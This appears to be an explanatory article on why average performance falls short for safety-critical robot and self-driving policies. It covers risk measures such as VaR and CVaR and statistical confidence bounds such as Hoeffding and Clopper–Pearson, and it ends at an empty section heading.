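# Why good average performance is not enough for safety-critical robots and self-driving cars, and what high-confidence policy learning asks for

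## What is a learned policy, and what is being asked of it?

A learned policy is a rule by which a robot or a self-driving car chooses its next action from what it observes. Engineers pick a flexible mathematical function, usually a neural network, and have a training algorithm adjust its internal numbers until its outputs suit the task, rather than writing the rule by hand. Learned policies drive cars, balance legged robots and move robot arms. Some of this work is safety-critical, meaning that a mistake can injure or kill someone. Researchers in high-confidence policy learning want a policy for such work to come with a figure for how well it will perform and a stated limit on the chance that the figure is wrong. Developers usually offer a video of the robot doing well, or an average score from a set of trials.

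### A car joining traffic

A self-driving car on a motorway slip road has to merge into moving traffic. Many times a second, its policy receives the car's speed, the length of road left and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and it returns a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. Researchers call the situation at one moment a state. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) defines a policy as a mapping from states to a probability distribution over actions, so the same policy may brake one time and speed up another time in the same state. The traffic adds far more variety, because a lorry may leave a wide gap one afternoon and a driver may close it the next.

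A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish. Here it begins when the car enters the slip road and ends when the car has settled in its lane or hit something. To grade rollouts, the designers assign each moment a number, called the reward. Suppose they subtract 1 for every second on the slip road, add 20 for a completed merge and subtract 1,000 for a collision. The total reward of a rollout is its return. A six-second merge has a return of 14, a twelve-second merge has 8, and a crash after five seconds has −1,005.

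The expected return is the average over all the rollouts that the policy could produce, with each return weighted by its probability. If 60% of merges take six seconds, 40% take twelve and none ends in a crash, the expected return is 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 8 = 11.6, a value that no single merge ever has. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, a talk that he gave between 2018 and 2021, writes the same quantity in a form equivalent to

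ρ(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γⁿRₙ]

Here π is the policy, Rₜ is the reward at step t, n is the last step, and E is the average over rollouts. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sums for the merging car use γ = 1, so every second counts the same.

Nobody can observe ρ(π) directly, because that would require running every merge that might happen. The simplest estimate, called a Monte Carlo estimate, is the policy's average return over a number of runs. If the reward is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one, the expected return is the probability of success, and the success rate is a Monte Carlo estimate of it.

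### How the policy comes to be

In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error, starting from a network whose actions are close to random. The developers run it through a great many merges, usually in a simulator because most of the early ones go badly, and the algorithm records the rewards. It then changes the network's numbers to make actions that led to high returns more likely, and the cycle repeats. In its standard form, the method aims to raise the expected return, so the average is both the target of training and the usual measure of the result. Someone has to write the reward beforehand, and *NIL* (Albaba, Li and colleagues, 2026) still counts the extensive engineering of reward functions among the burdens of the approach. In the merging example, a car penalized too heavily for waiting learns to force its way in, while one penalized too lightly dawdles on the slip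 road. The three-part reward above also ignores the driver behind, who may have to brake hard.

Learning from demonstrations avoids some of this. A demonstration is an example of a task done by a human or an expert, such as a recording of the situation and a skilled driver's action at each moment of a merge. Niekum's lecture *Imitation Learning* gives practical reasons for the method: a general-purpose robot faces a huge number of possible tasks, many are hard to describe formally, and it is impractical to have an expert engineer program each one. In behavior cloning, the most direct version, the algorithm trains the network to output the expert's action in each recorded situation. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) warn in *SAFE-GIL* that a policy learned this way can make errors that lead to safety violations. A second version, inverse reinforcement learning, first infers what reward the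 demonstrator was pursuing and then looks for a policy that does well by that reward. The inference has no unique answer because, as Brown and Niekum point out, infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behavior. For example, a driver who leaves a long gap may care about safety, fuel, or a passenger who gets carsick.

A policy learned from demonstrations still has an expected return, or average total reward, but it is measured by the demonstrator's reward, which nobody has written down. The developers can count crashes and time merges, but to combine these into a total they must decide or infer how much each mattered to the person who drove.

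A showcase is a public video or live show of a robot at its best. People in the field also call this a "demo", which is easy to confuse with the demonstrations used to train a policy. Somebody chooses what to show in a showcase after the policy has been trained. One of Niekum's slides has the heading "Never trust a robot video!" A clip of one flawless merge shows that the car can merge, but not how many attempts came before it or how they ended.

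### The claim from Texas

*Probabilistically Safe and Correct Imitation Learning* makes the argument for high confidence briefly. It is a project description from Good Systems, the University of Texas at Austin's research program on AI that benefits society. The project was by Scott Niekum, then a computer scientist at the university, and Ravi Srinivasan of its Applied Research Laboratories. It was small, with a grant that Niekum lists as $100,000 for the year from June 2019.

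Good Systems divides research by the kind of performance it reports. Best-case work reports a single showcase demo, while average-case work reports a measure such as expected return or success rate. According to Good Systems, most AI research stops at one of these two, and in safety-critical tasks "average case performance is often not good enough". A self-driving car, for example, should act safely with high confidence, not just do well on average. Niekum and Srinivasan therefore adopted high-confidence policy learning as a criterion for judging systems and set out to find algorithms that meet it.

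Good Systems gives no count to support the word "most", but there is independent support for it in robot learning. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes the success rate as the dominant metric in the field's literature, especially for experiments on physical robots. It adds that papers commonly report this rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as a success. Readers therefore often cannot tell how much evidence supports these averages.

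The project focused on robots that ordinary people teach by showing them what to do, in homes and other places that no programmer has seen. According to Good Systems, the most successful methods for this gave no guarantee of performance or safety. High-confidence algorithms had worked well in applications with plenty of data and good models (mathematical descriptions of how the world responds to each action), but robots tend to lack both. A website can try an advertisement on a million visitors, while a robot arm that breaks a plate at each failure gets far fewer trials. The project's main product was Bayesian REX, an imitation-learning algorithm that also estimates how uncertain its result is. In its annual report, Good Systems (2020) said the team had tested the algorithm in simulation and moved on to a real robot.

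Both researchers behind the 2017 paper have continued to work on the subject. Niekum moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2022, where he directs a laboratory for safe, confident and aligned learning. Daniel Brown, his former doctoral student, lectured on the same agenda in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025). He takes robustness to mean acceptable behavior under uncertainty and in unusual circumstances, so the merging car would have to behave acceptably when the gap is closing as well as when it is wide.

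### Safety as correctness plus confidence

Niekum begins by separating five of the meanings "safe" has in this literature. A self-driving car may be safe in the sense that it provably never crashes as long as some model of the world holds. A stock-trading program may be safe because its risk of loss stays within a limit, and an image classifier because it resists tampering with its data. An advertising policy may be safe because each update very probably improves it, and a walking robot because it can try out new gaits without falling. A system can be safe in one sense but not in another. For example, a merging policy that never crashes in a model where other drivers hold their speed could still crash on a real road, where drivers change speed.

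Niekum proposes defining safety as correctness plus confidence. Correctness means that the policy meets or exceeds some measure of performance. Confidence is a guarantee, possibly a probabilistic one, that it does so. For the merging car, the developers might set a performance floor, the lowest performance they will accept, at an expected return of 11 and ask for 95% confidence that the policy reaches it. A method that certifies policies this way would wrongly pass a substandard one at most 5% of the time. The developers need the floor to define what they are confident about, and the confidence level to know how far to rely on a policy that may well be good enough.

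Whoever applies the formula chooses the measure and the floor. A developer who set the floor at one crash in ten merges could satisfy the formula with a terrible car. This is a limitation, but it is useful in practice because people who call a robot safe must name the standard they mean, and others can then dispute it.

Niekum arranges the existing methods along a spectrum, from those that need perfect models to those that give no guarantee. Formal verification is at the perfect-model end. Engineers write a model of the car, the road and the other vehicles, then prove that within the model the car never breaks a stated rule, such as keeping a minimum distance. A related technique, synthesis, builds the controller from the rule so that the proof holds from the start. If the model is right, the car is certain to obey the rule. If the engineers left out motorcyclists who ride between lanes,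 the proof does not cover them.

Probabilistic methods are in the middle. Many of them rely on concentration inequalities, formulas that limit how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. These formulas need no model of the traffic, and they hold for any pattern of good and bad merges as long as the returns stay within a known range. However, they often need much more data than a robot can collect. At the far end are training methods that keep each new version of a policy close to the previous one, so that a single update is unlikely to ruin it. These methods are practical for everyday use and give developers reason to hope for steady progress, but they don't guarantee any bound on how the finished policy will behave.

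Niekum wants to make probabilistic guarantees practical for robots, mainly by dropping assumptions that he considers mistaken. One is that a researcher who doesn't know the demonstrator's true reward can do no better than plan for the worst reward imaginable. In the abstract for his Brown University talk *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, Niekum (2019) called probabilistic guarantees of safety and performance critical before anyone deploys learning robots in the real world. PeARL, the laboratory he directed at Texas, gave examples in its *Research Questions*: disposing of a hazardous material correctly, or getting better at clearing a dinner table while keeping collisions and spills very unlikely.

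### Two complaints about the average

A good average can hide rare disasters. In the earlier example of a car with an expected return of 11.6, if one merge in 10,000 ended in a crash after five seconds, the expected return would fall to about 11.5, the same as if every merge took a tenth of a second longer. Running more trials would not solve this problem, because even the exact expected return can hide rare crashes. Brown and Niekum describe a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed, using a factory-installed policy designed for an average patient. Before it lifts someone with a particular back injury, the staff would want to know whether the policy is safe for that person, and they cannot learn that from a good average score across all patients.

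The other complaint is that an estimate from few trials can be wrong. A policy that crashes in one merge out of a hundred will get through twenty test merges without a crash about four times in five, and its developers would report a perfect record in good faith. The missing information that Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain of matters because a 95% success rate from twenty runs is far weaker evidence than the same rate from two thousand.

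High confidence by itself addresses only the uncertainty of the estimate. Niekum describes safe off-policy evaluation, which means judging a new policy from data recorded while another was in control, as the search for a probabilistic lower bound on expected performance. Such a test could show with 99% confidence that the car that crashes once in 10,000 merges scores at least 11 on average, because its crashes hardly change the average. Good Systems describes the Texas project inconsistently on this point. Its annual report refers to cars that perform well with high confidence, while the project description refers to cars that act safely with high confidence. A bound on the average is enough to show good performance, but showing safe action requires a different measure, such as the failure probability (the chance that one merge ends in a crash), and enough evidence to bound it.

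## How can a policy with a high average be unsafe?

A small gain on every ordinary trip can outweigh a rare disaster in the expected return. Suppose a taxi company is choosing between two driving policies. Policy A has a return of 100 on a normal trip, but one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash with a return of −1,000. Policy B drives more cautiously, never crashes and has a return of 95 on every trip. A's expected return is 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 98.9, so a company that compares only averages will choose A. Over 1,000 trips with one crash, A's total return is 4,995 higher than B's on the 999 normal trips and 1,095 lower on the trip that crashes.

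In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in a car that does not crash on average. They also reject judging a car by its worst possible trip, because a car built never to crash would never drive at all. They want measures of risk that fall between these two extremes.

### Measuring the worst trips

Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) both describe the bad end of the range of outcomes. They apply to losses, so let the loss L of a trip be its return with the sign reversed: a normal trip with policy A has a loss of −100 and a crash has a loss of 1,000. For a level α such as 99%,

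VaR_α(L) = the smallest z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ α

CVaR_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1

VaR is the loss that a trip stays at or below in a share α of cases. CVaR averages the VaR over every level from α up to 1, which gives the average loss within the worst share 1 − α of trips. (Some papers use α for the share in the tail, so their 1% is the 99% here.)

Under policy A, 99.9% of trips have a loss of −100, so A's 99% VaR is −100. B's is −95. Lower loss is better, so A again looks better. The crash lies beyond the 99% point, so the result would be the same even if a crash had a loss of a million. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) criticizes VaR partly because it does not reflect how severe the damage is. Once the level passes 99.9%, A's VaR jumps from −100 to 1,000.

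In 1,000 typical trips with policy A, the worst 1% are the crash and nine normal trips, and their average return is (−1,000 + 9 × 100) / 10 = −10. A's 99% CVaR is therefore a loss of 10, compared with −95 for B, where a lower loss is better. B's advantage does not depend on choosing exactly 1%. A's average return over its worst 5% of trips is 78, and it reaches B's 95 only when the worst 22% are included.

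CVaR includes only nine of policy A's normal trips because it counts just enough of the borderline trips to fill the worst 1%. Acerbi and Tasche, who call CVaR expected shortfall, define it this way. A programmer who instead averaged every return at or below the 1% point, which is 100 for policy A, would include all the trips and get 98.9, the ordinary mean. With Acerbi and Tasche's definition, CVaR also changes smoothly as the level changes, instead of jumping.

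In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues call the expected return limiting for many problems and consider VaR or CVaR more appropriate for safety-critical uses such as automated healthcare.

### Pricing the crash properly

An economist could reply that the average is the right measure and the penalty for a crash is too small. If a crash scores −10,000 instead of −1,000, A's expected return falls to 99.9 − 10 = 89.9, and B has the higher average at any penalty above 4,900. This argument relies on expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. According to the theory, a person whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the average of a numerical score, called utility. A developer who assigns the right utility to every outcome can then rank policies by their average utility, without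 a special measure for the worst trips.

The theory also offers a way to check the penalty for a crash. Under its continuity axiom, if a sure outcome lies between a better one and a worse one, there is some probability at which a person would be indifferent between the sure outcome and a gamble on the other two. Here the sure outcome is B's 95, and the gamble is between a normal trip at 100 and a crash. With the crash at −1,000, the two are equal when one trip in 220 ends in a crash. At −10,000, they are equal at one in 2,020. If a company would not accept a crash every 220 trips to gain five points on each normal trip, −1,000 is too small a penalty.

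Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of check to published research. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. They first compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Under seven of the nine reward functions, the crash scored higher. They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored lower than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would score no worse than a parked one. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards, and reward functions in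 research papers may differ from those that companies use on public roads.

The penalties are kept low for a practical reason. A car crashes often early in training, and if the penalty for crashing is too high, the algorithm learns to keep the car still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight research teams that told them how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the numbers until they were satisfied with how the car behaved. Majumdar and Pavone call this "cost function hacking" and warn that it can produce irrational behavior.

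Some outcomes are easier to price than others. To put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death, the US Department of Transportation uses the value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues were surprised to find such a direct conversion. They had more trouble putting a price on obeying the law, because fines, hours in court and time in prison come in different units, and none of them includes the harm to other people.

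A small test can mislead the company even if it has set the right penalty for a crash. If it tries policy A on 50 trips, the chance of seeing no crash is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. The measured average is then exactly 100, whatever the penalty, and A appears to beat B. If one of the 50 trips ends in a crash, the measured average is 78 with the lower penalty and −102 with the higher one. The company runs only one test, and no 50-trip test can produce a figure close to the true average of 98.9 or 89.9, although the results of many such tests would average out to it.

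Switching to CVaR does not solve this problem, because in a test without a crash the worst trips also return 100. The economist is right about how to rank policies whose crash rates are known, but a company with 50 trips does not know A's crash rate. Majumdar and Pavone add that experiments have repeatedly found that people dislike gambles with unknown odds more than the standard theory allows. A passenger in a new car faces such unknown odds of a crash, though an economist may call the dislike a human failing.

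### Road types, victims and whole fleets

An average over all trips can also hide where the crashes happen. Suppose one in ten of policy A's trips is on unlit rural roads, where one trip in 100 ends in a crash, and A never crashes anywhere else. The overall crash rate is still one in 1,000 and the average is still 98.9, but A averages 100 on ordinary roads and only 89 on rural ones. The company would do best to use A on ordinary roads and B on rural ones, for an average of 99.5, but it could not discover this from the overall average. If it moved all its taxis to unlit rural roads and still used A, the average would drop to 89.

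Such differences are large on real roads. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the state's turnpike.

The same thing happens when one policy has to do many tasks. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy trained for the highest average may do badly on the difficult ones. In their simplest example, an agent must take five steps without slipping. If the chance of slipping is p at each step, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is 95% on a floor where p is 1% and 33% on one where p is 20%. The average, 64%, is far from the success rate on either floor. The paper therefore defines safety as the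 share of tasks on which the policy's expected performance reaches a chosen threshold. If the two kinds of road are the tasks and the threshold is 95, A's safety is 90% and B's is 100%.

Total harm can also fall while harm to one group rises. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a self-driving car kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall, yet may not be acceptable. They also cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report, which recommends that no category of road user should face more risk, even if harm to road users overall goes down.

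The developers could try to correct for this by weighting deaths differently, but the 900 lives would still count as a gain unless a pedestrian's death counted more than ten times as much as an occupant's. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, considers any single weighted number the wrong approach because it lets safety gains for one group offset losses for another. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he prefers separate minimum standards, all of which a car must meet. One would be that crashes are no more frequent than with human drivers, and another that no identifiable group faces substantially more risk. His example is a country where road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children hit on school crossings by cars running red lights.

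Koopman says he does not expect this to happen, and the example is better evidence of what the public would tolerate than of what is right. Someone who weighs every death equally could accept the 10,000 deaths as a great improvement and still want the cars fixed. To do either, they would need to know who died as well as how many.

Finally, cars that share a policy can fail together. Suppose 1,000 taxis each make one trip a day with policy A. If their crashes are unrelated, there is about one crash a day. If all the crashes instead come from a fault that affects every car on one day in 1,000, there are 1,000 crashes on that day and none on the other 999. The average is 98.9 per trip in both cases. Koopman and Widen give a bad software update, a power cut that affects traffic lights and an overloaded mobile network as possible causes of shared failures.

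Shared faults also make tests less informative. In 50 days, the 1,000 taxis would complete 50,000 trips. If crashes were unrelated, the company would see about 50. With the shared fault, it would have a 95% chance of seeing none, the same chance as if it tested one taxi for 50 trips.

### The case for coherent risk measures

Majumdar and Pavone want roboticists to choose a risk measure by asking what conditions any sensible one should meet. They take the idea from finance, where Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions and called the measures that meet them coherent. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the idea led the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk in its guidelines for banks in 2014.

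Majumdar and Pavone apply the conditions to robots by imagining a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover what the robot may cost. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. Monotonicity means that a robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit. Translation invariance means that adding a fixed fee of 50 raises the deposit by 50, and positive homogeneity means that doubling every cost doubles the deposit. Subadditivity means that the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other fails.

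Majumdar and Pavone add two more conditions. Robots whose costs always rise and fall together should get no discount, and robots with the same probabilities of the same costs should need the same deposit. CVaR meets all six conditions.

These conditions rule out some popular measures, including one common in robotics, the average cost plus the variance (a measure of how widely the costs spread). Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely situations. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the second does worse in one situation and the same in the other three. Yet the average plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so a robot that used this measure would pick the worse controller because its costs are less spread out.

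Value at risk (VaR) is not subadditive, as policy A shows. In this example, eleven taxis each make one trip per day. The table reports results as returns, so higher is better.

| Taxis using policy A | Expected return per day | Return at the 99% VaR | Average return on the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One taxi | 98.9 | 100 | −10 |
| Eleven taxis, unrelated crashes | 1,087.9 | 0 | −6 |
| Eleven taxis that all crash together | 1,087.9 | 1,100 | −110 |

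A single taxi crashes on fewer than 1% of days, so the crash does not affect its 99% VaR. With eleven independent taxis, the chance of at least one crash on a given day is just over 1%, and the VaR now corresponds to a day with ten normal trips and one crash. The eleven taxis' separate VaRs add up to 1,100, but the VaR of the whole fleet is 0. A fleet whose taxis all crash at once also has a better VaR than one whose taxis crash independently. The independent fleet has the better CVaR, as it should, and the expected return is the same for both.

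Coherent measures also help when the probabilities are uncertain. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every coherent measure equals the expected cost under the worst set of probabilities within some range. For the 99% CVaR, the range allows any outcome to be up to 100 times as likely as first assumed. In the worst case, Policy A would crash once in ten trips, and its expected return would be 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 100 = −10, the same figure as before. A company that judges A by its 99% CVaR therefore also allows for a large error in its estimate of the crash rate. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) describes coherent measures as well regarded for their mathematical properties and their use in robotics.

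The expected cost and the worst possible cost both meet all six conditions, so the conditions do not settle the argument with the economist. A company that accepts them has a reason to avoid VaR, but it still has to decide how much weight to give the worst trips.

### Objections to VaR and CVaR

VaR has defenders in finance. *Subadditivity re–examined* reports, from theory and simulations, that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. That is a fair answer where VaR is subadditive, but a rare crash with a fixed, large loss is the kind of loss for which subadditivity fails in the table. VaR would also still ignore how severe the losses beyond its threshold are.

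VaR is easier to defend when the only question is whether the car crashes. Keeping VaR below some loss is the same as limiting the probability of a larger loss, which engineers call a chance constraint. Majumdar and Pavone accept such limits for yes-or-no events such as collisions. The taxi company could require fewer than one crash in 10,000 trips, and policy A would fail without anyone having to assign a loss to a crash. But a scraped bumper and a death would count the same unless the company set a separate limit for each.

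CVaR can be too cautious. Suppose A's "crash" were only a cancelled trip with a return of 0. A's expected return would be 99.9, but its average over the worst 1% of trips would be 90, still below B's 95. A company that followed the 99% CVaR would choose B, giving up almost five points per trip to avoid cancelling one trip in 1,000. Like the crash price in the economist's method, α partly determines how much average return to give up to avoid rare bad outcomes, and it is no easier to justify. CVaR also still needs a crash price, because Majumdar and Pavone's deposit requires every cost to be in money.

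They have doubts about some of their own conditions. Subadditivity makes sense for two robots that can work separately, but a humanoid robot may have to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target at the same time. It cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what adding up their separate risks would mean. Under another condition, equal probabilities of equal costs carry equal risk. If a pedestrian's death and a passenger's death have the same cost, CVaR cannot show that risk has moved from one group to the other, so the company has to measure each group's risk separately.

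CVaR assessments made at different times can also conflict. Suppose a company requires an average return of at least 0 over the worst half of trips. On wet days, a quarter of trips return −10 and the rest return 10, so the worst half averages 0. On dry days, every trip returns 0. The policy passes in either weather. The evening before, when wet and dry weather are equally likely, the worst half of all possible trips averages −2.5, so the policy fails. Majumdar and Pavone describe the same problem and recommend assessing risk step by step, working backward from the end of the task. This removes the contradiction, but they admit the resulting number is harder to interpret.

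CVaR also needs a lot of data, whether a company uses it to test or train a policy, because only the worst trips enter the calculation directly. If the company ran policy A for 5,000 trips, the worst 1% would be 50 trips, and on average only five of them would be crashes.

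## What does a high-confidence bound say?

The formal version of correctness plus confidence comes from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user chooses a performance floor ρ₋ and a permitted chance of error δ. A learning algorithm is safe if

Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ₋) ≤ δ

In the merging car example, where the floor is 11 and the confidence is 95%, δ is 0.05. The algorithm may also return no policy, for example because it has too little data, and this never counts as an error. An algorithm that never returned a policy would therefore meet this definition of safety without being useful.

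### Chance in the data

The 5% is the maximum chance of collecting data that leads the algorithm to approve a policy below the floor. Suppose 1,000 companies ran the same algorithm, each on its own recordings of the same kind of traffic. A few would happen to record unusually easy merges, and the algorithm might approve a poor policy as a result. On average, at most 50 of the 1,000 companies would get a policy below the floor.

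Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), write the condition more generally as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g measures how far that policy breaks a limit the user has set. Setting g(π) = ρ₋ − ρ(π) gives the 2015 condition. Only D is random in the formula, so the condition classifies algorithms, rather than individual policies, as acceptable or unacceptable.

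Once the algorithm has returned a policy, that policy is either above the floor or below it, and which one is no longer a matter of chance. Thomas and colleagues call a policy safe when the evidence puts it above the floor with confidence 1 − δ, but they add that this describes our belief given the data, not the policy itself. The same policy in the same car can therefore be "safe" after 5,000 recorded merges and not after 50.

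In the simplest case, developers use n runs of a fixed policy π to compute a lower bound L on its expected return ρ(π). Schnitzer and colleagues require that Pr(ρ(π) ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ. The expected return is fixed but unknown, while L varies from one set of runs to the next. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses the same convention, with the probability taken over the draw of the test runs.

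Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, checked such bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots. They set δ = 0.2, computed each bound from 100 rollouts, and repeated this 1,000 times with fresh rollouts. Some of the bounds were wrong, but never more than the one in five that this δ permits. They also note that only probabilistic bounds like these are possible without assumptions about how the results are distributed. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page on the 2019 work for general readers, adds a practical reason for accepting such bounds, since an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm would be unable to act.

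### Which quantity, and how certain

A guarantee requires choosing which quantity to bound, such as the expected return or the failure probability, and how certain the bound should be. People often confuse these two choices. In "a 99% VaR with 95% confidence", 99% is the share of trips that do no worse than the value at risk (VaR), and 95% is the share of repeated tests that would produce a correct bound.

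The taxi company's policy A shows the difference. It returns 100 on a normal trip and −1,000 on the one trip in 1,000 that ends in a crash. Suppose the company runs it for 5,000 trips and sees five crashes, which exactly matches the long-run rate. The table applies Vincent and colleagues' formulas, converted from losses to returns.

| Quantity | True value | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
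|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 98.9 | at least 79.9 | at least 75.3 |
| Return at the 99% VaR | 100 | at least 100 | at least 100 |
| Average return on the worst 1% of trips (CVaR) | −10 | at least −1,000 | at least −1,000 |
| Failure probability | 0.10% | at most 0.21% | at most 0.26% |
| Worst possible return | −1,000 | none from trips alone | none from trips alone |

The VaR bound is the return of one of the recorded trips, here roughly the fortieth worst, which was a normal trip. The CVaR bound is no better than the worst return the company already knew was possible. With this formula, the company needs about 15,000 trips to get a better CVaR bound at 95% confidence, or about 23,000 at 99%.

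The bounds on the mean and on CVaR also depend on knowing the worst possible return in advance. Otherwise, a disaster too rare to appear in the data could be bad enough to pull the true average below any bound the company announced. VaR doesn't depend on how bad such rare disasters are, so its bound doesn't require this knowledge. Data from trips alone can't establish the worst possible return, however many trips there are, because a worse outcome may not have happened yet. The company knows the worst return is −1,000 only because it set that penalty.

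Moving to the right in the table doesn't change the quantity in the row, so a 99% confidence bound on expected return is still a bound on an average. If the company ran policy A for about 183,000 trips and saw the expected 183 crashes, it could say with 99% confidence that A's average return is at least 95, the return of the policy that never crashes. With 275,000 trips, it could say so with 99.9% confidence. The claim would be correct even though A crashes once in 1,000 trips.

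### Deriving a bound on the average

The table's figures for expected return agree with an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It applies to n independent rollouts of one policy under the same conditions, with returns that always lie within a range of width b. Let X̄ be the average return and ρ the true expected return. The danger is that X̄ exceeds ρ by some amount t or more, making the policy look better than it is.

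The proof starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has average m can reach a value c in at most a share m/c of cases. Applied to exp(sn(X̄ − ρ)), for any positive number s, it gives

Pr(X̄ − ρ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−snt) × E[exp(sn(X̄ − ρ))]

Because the rollouts are independent, the average on the right splits into n equal factors, one per rollout. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²b²/8). His argument uses the fact that a number within a range of width b has a variance of at most b²/4. The whole right-hand side is therefore at most exp(−snt + ns²b²/8). This is smallest at s = 4t/b², which leaves

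Pr(X̄ − ρ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/b²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ ≥ X̄ − b√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

For policy A, b is 1,100. After 50 trips without a crash, the sample average is 100, but the margin at 95% confidence is 190, so the company can claim only that A averages at least −90. After 5,000 trips, the margin is 19. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% with the same number of trips makes it only 24% larger.

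If the company follows the economist's advice and penalizes crashes properly, the width b grows. With a crash at −10,000, b rises to 10,100, and the company needs about 84 times as many trips for the same margin. Vincent and colleagues use a later bound by the statistician T. W. Anderson that is never worse than Hoeffding's and often better, though the two are equal for policy A.

Many engineers would use Student's t-test, which replaces the range b with the spread seen in the sample. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) calls bounds of this sort "semi-safe" because they assume that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable but false. In the 2015 paper's simulation with rare, very high values, the t-test was conservative in small samples.

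Crashes are rare, very low values, so the t-test's lower bound is usually too high. Fifty trips without a crash all score 100, and with no spread in the scores, the t-test gives a lower bound of exactly 100, which is above the policy's true average. Since 95% of 50-trip tests of policy A contain no crash, a "95% confidence" bound from the t-test would be wrong 95% of the time.

### Fifty clean trials

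When the only question is whether a rollout fails, a much tighter bound is available, and its derivation is short. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n independent rollouts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals δ when

p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If the true failure probability were higher than this value of p, a clean record would have a probability below δ. So a company that reports this value as an upper bound after a clean record will be wrong with probability at most δ.

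At 95% confidence, 50 clean trials allow a failure probability of up to 5.8%. Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed for a chosen limit p, which is ln δ / ln(1 − p), rounded up. A limit of 1% takes 299 clean trials, and 0.1% takes 2,995. Policy A has only two possible returns, so a failure probability of at most 5.8% means its expected return is at least 100 − 0.058 × 1,100, or about 36. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of only −90 from the same 50 trips.

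If some trials fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest failure probability at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed is at least δ. One failure in 50 trials raises the 95% bound from 5.8% to 9.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for certifying policies whose inner workings are hidden, uses this bound because common approximations are too optimistic when the failure probability is near 0 or 1, as it is in safety tests.

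Published lower bounds can differ for the same test results because some are one-sided and others are two-sided. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that 20 successes in 20 trials give a 95% lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, while the formula above gives 86.1%. The survey uses a two-sided interval, which divides the allowed 5% chance of error equally between overestimating and underestimating the success rate. The formula above assigns all 5% to overestimating it, which suits someone who worries only that the robot is worse than it looks.

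The trials also have to be independent and alike. The survey warns that a shared setup or operator, or continuous running, may make robot trials dependent on one another. If all 50 trials took place on one dry afternoon with one well-calibrated car, they may provide far less evidence about the fleet than 50 independent trials would.

### What δ is not

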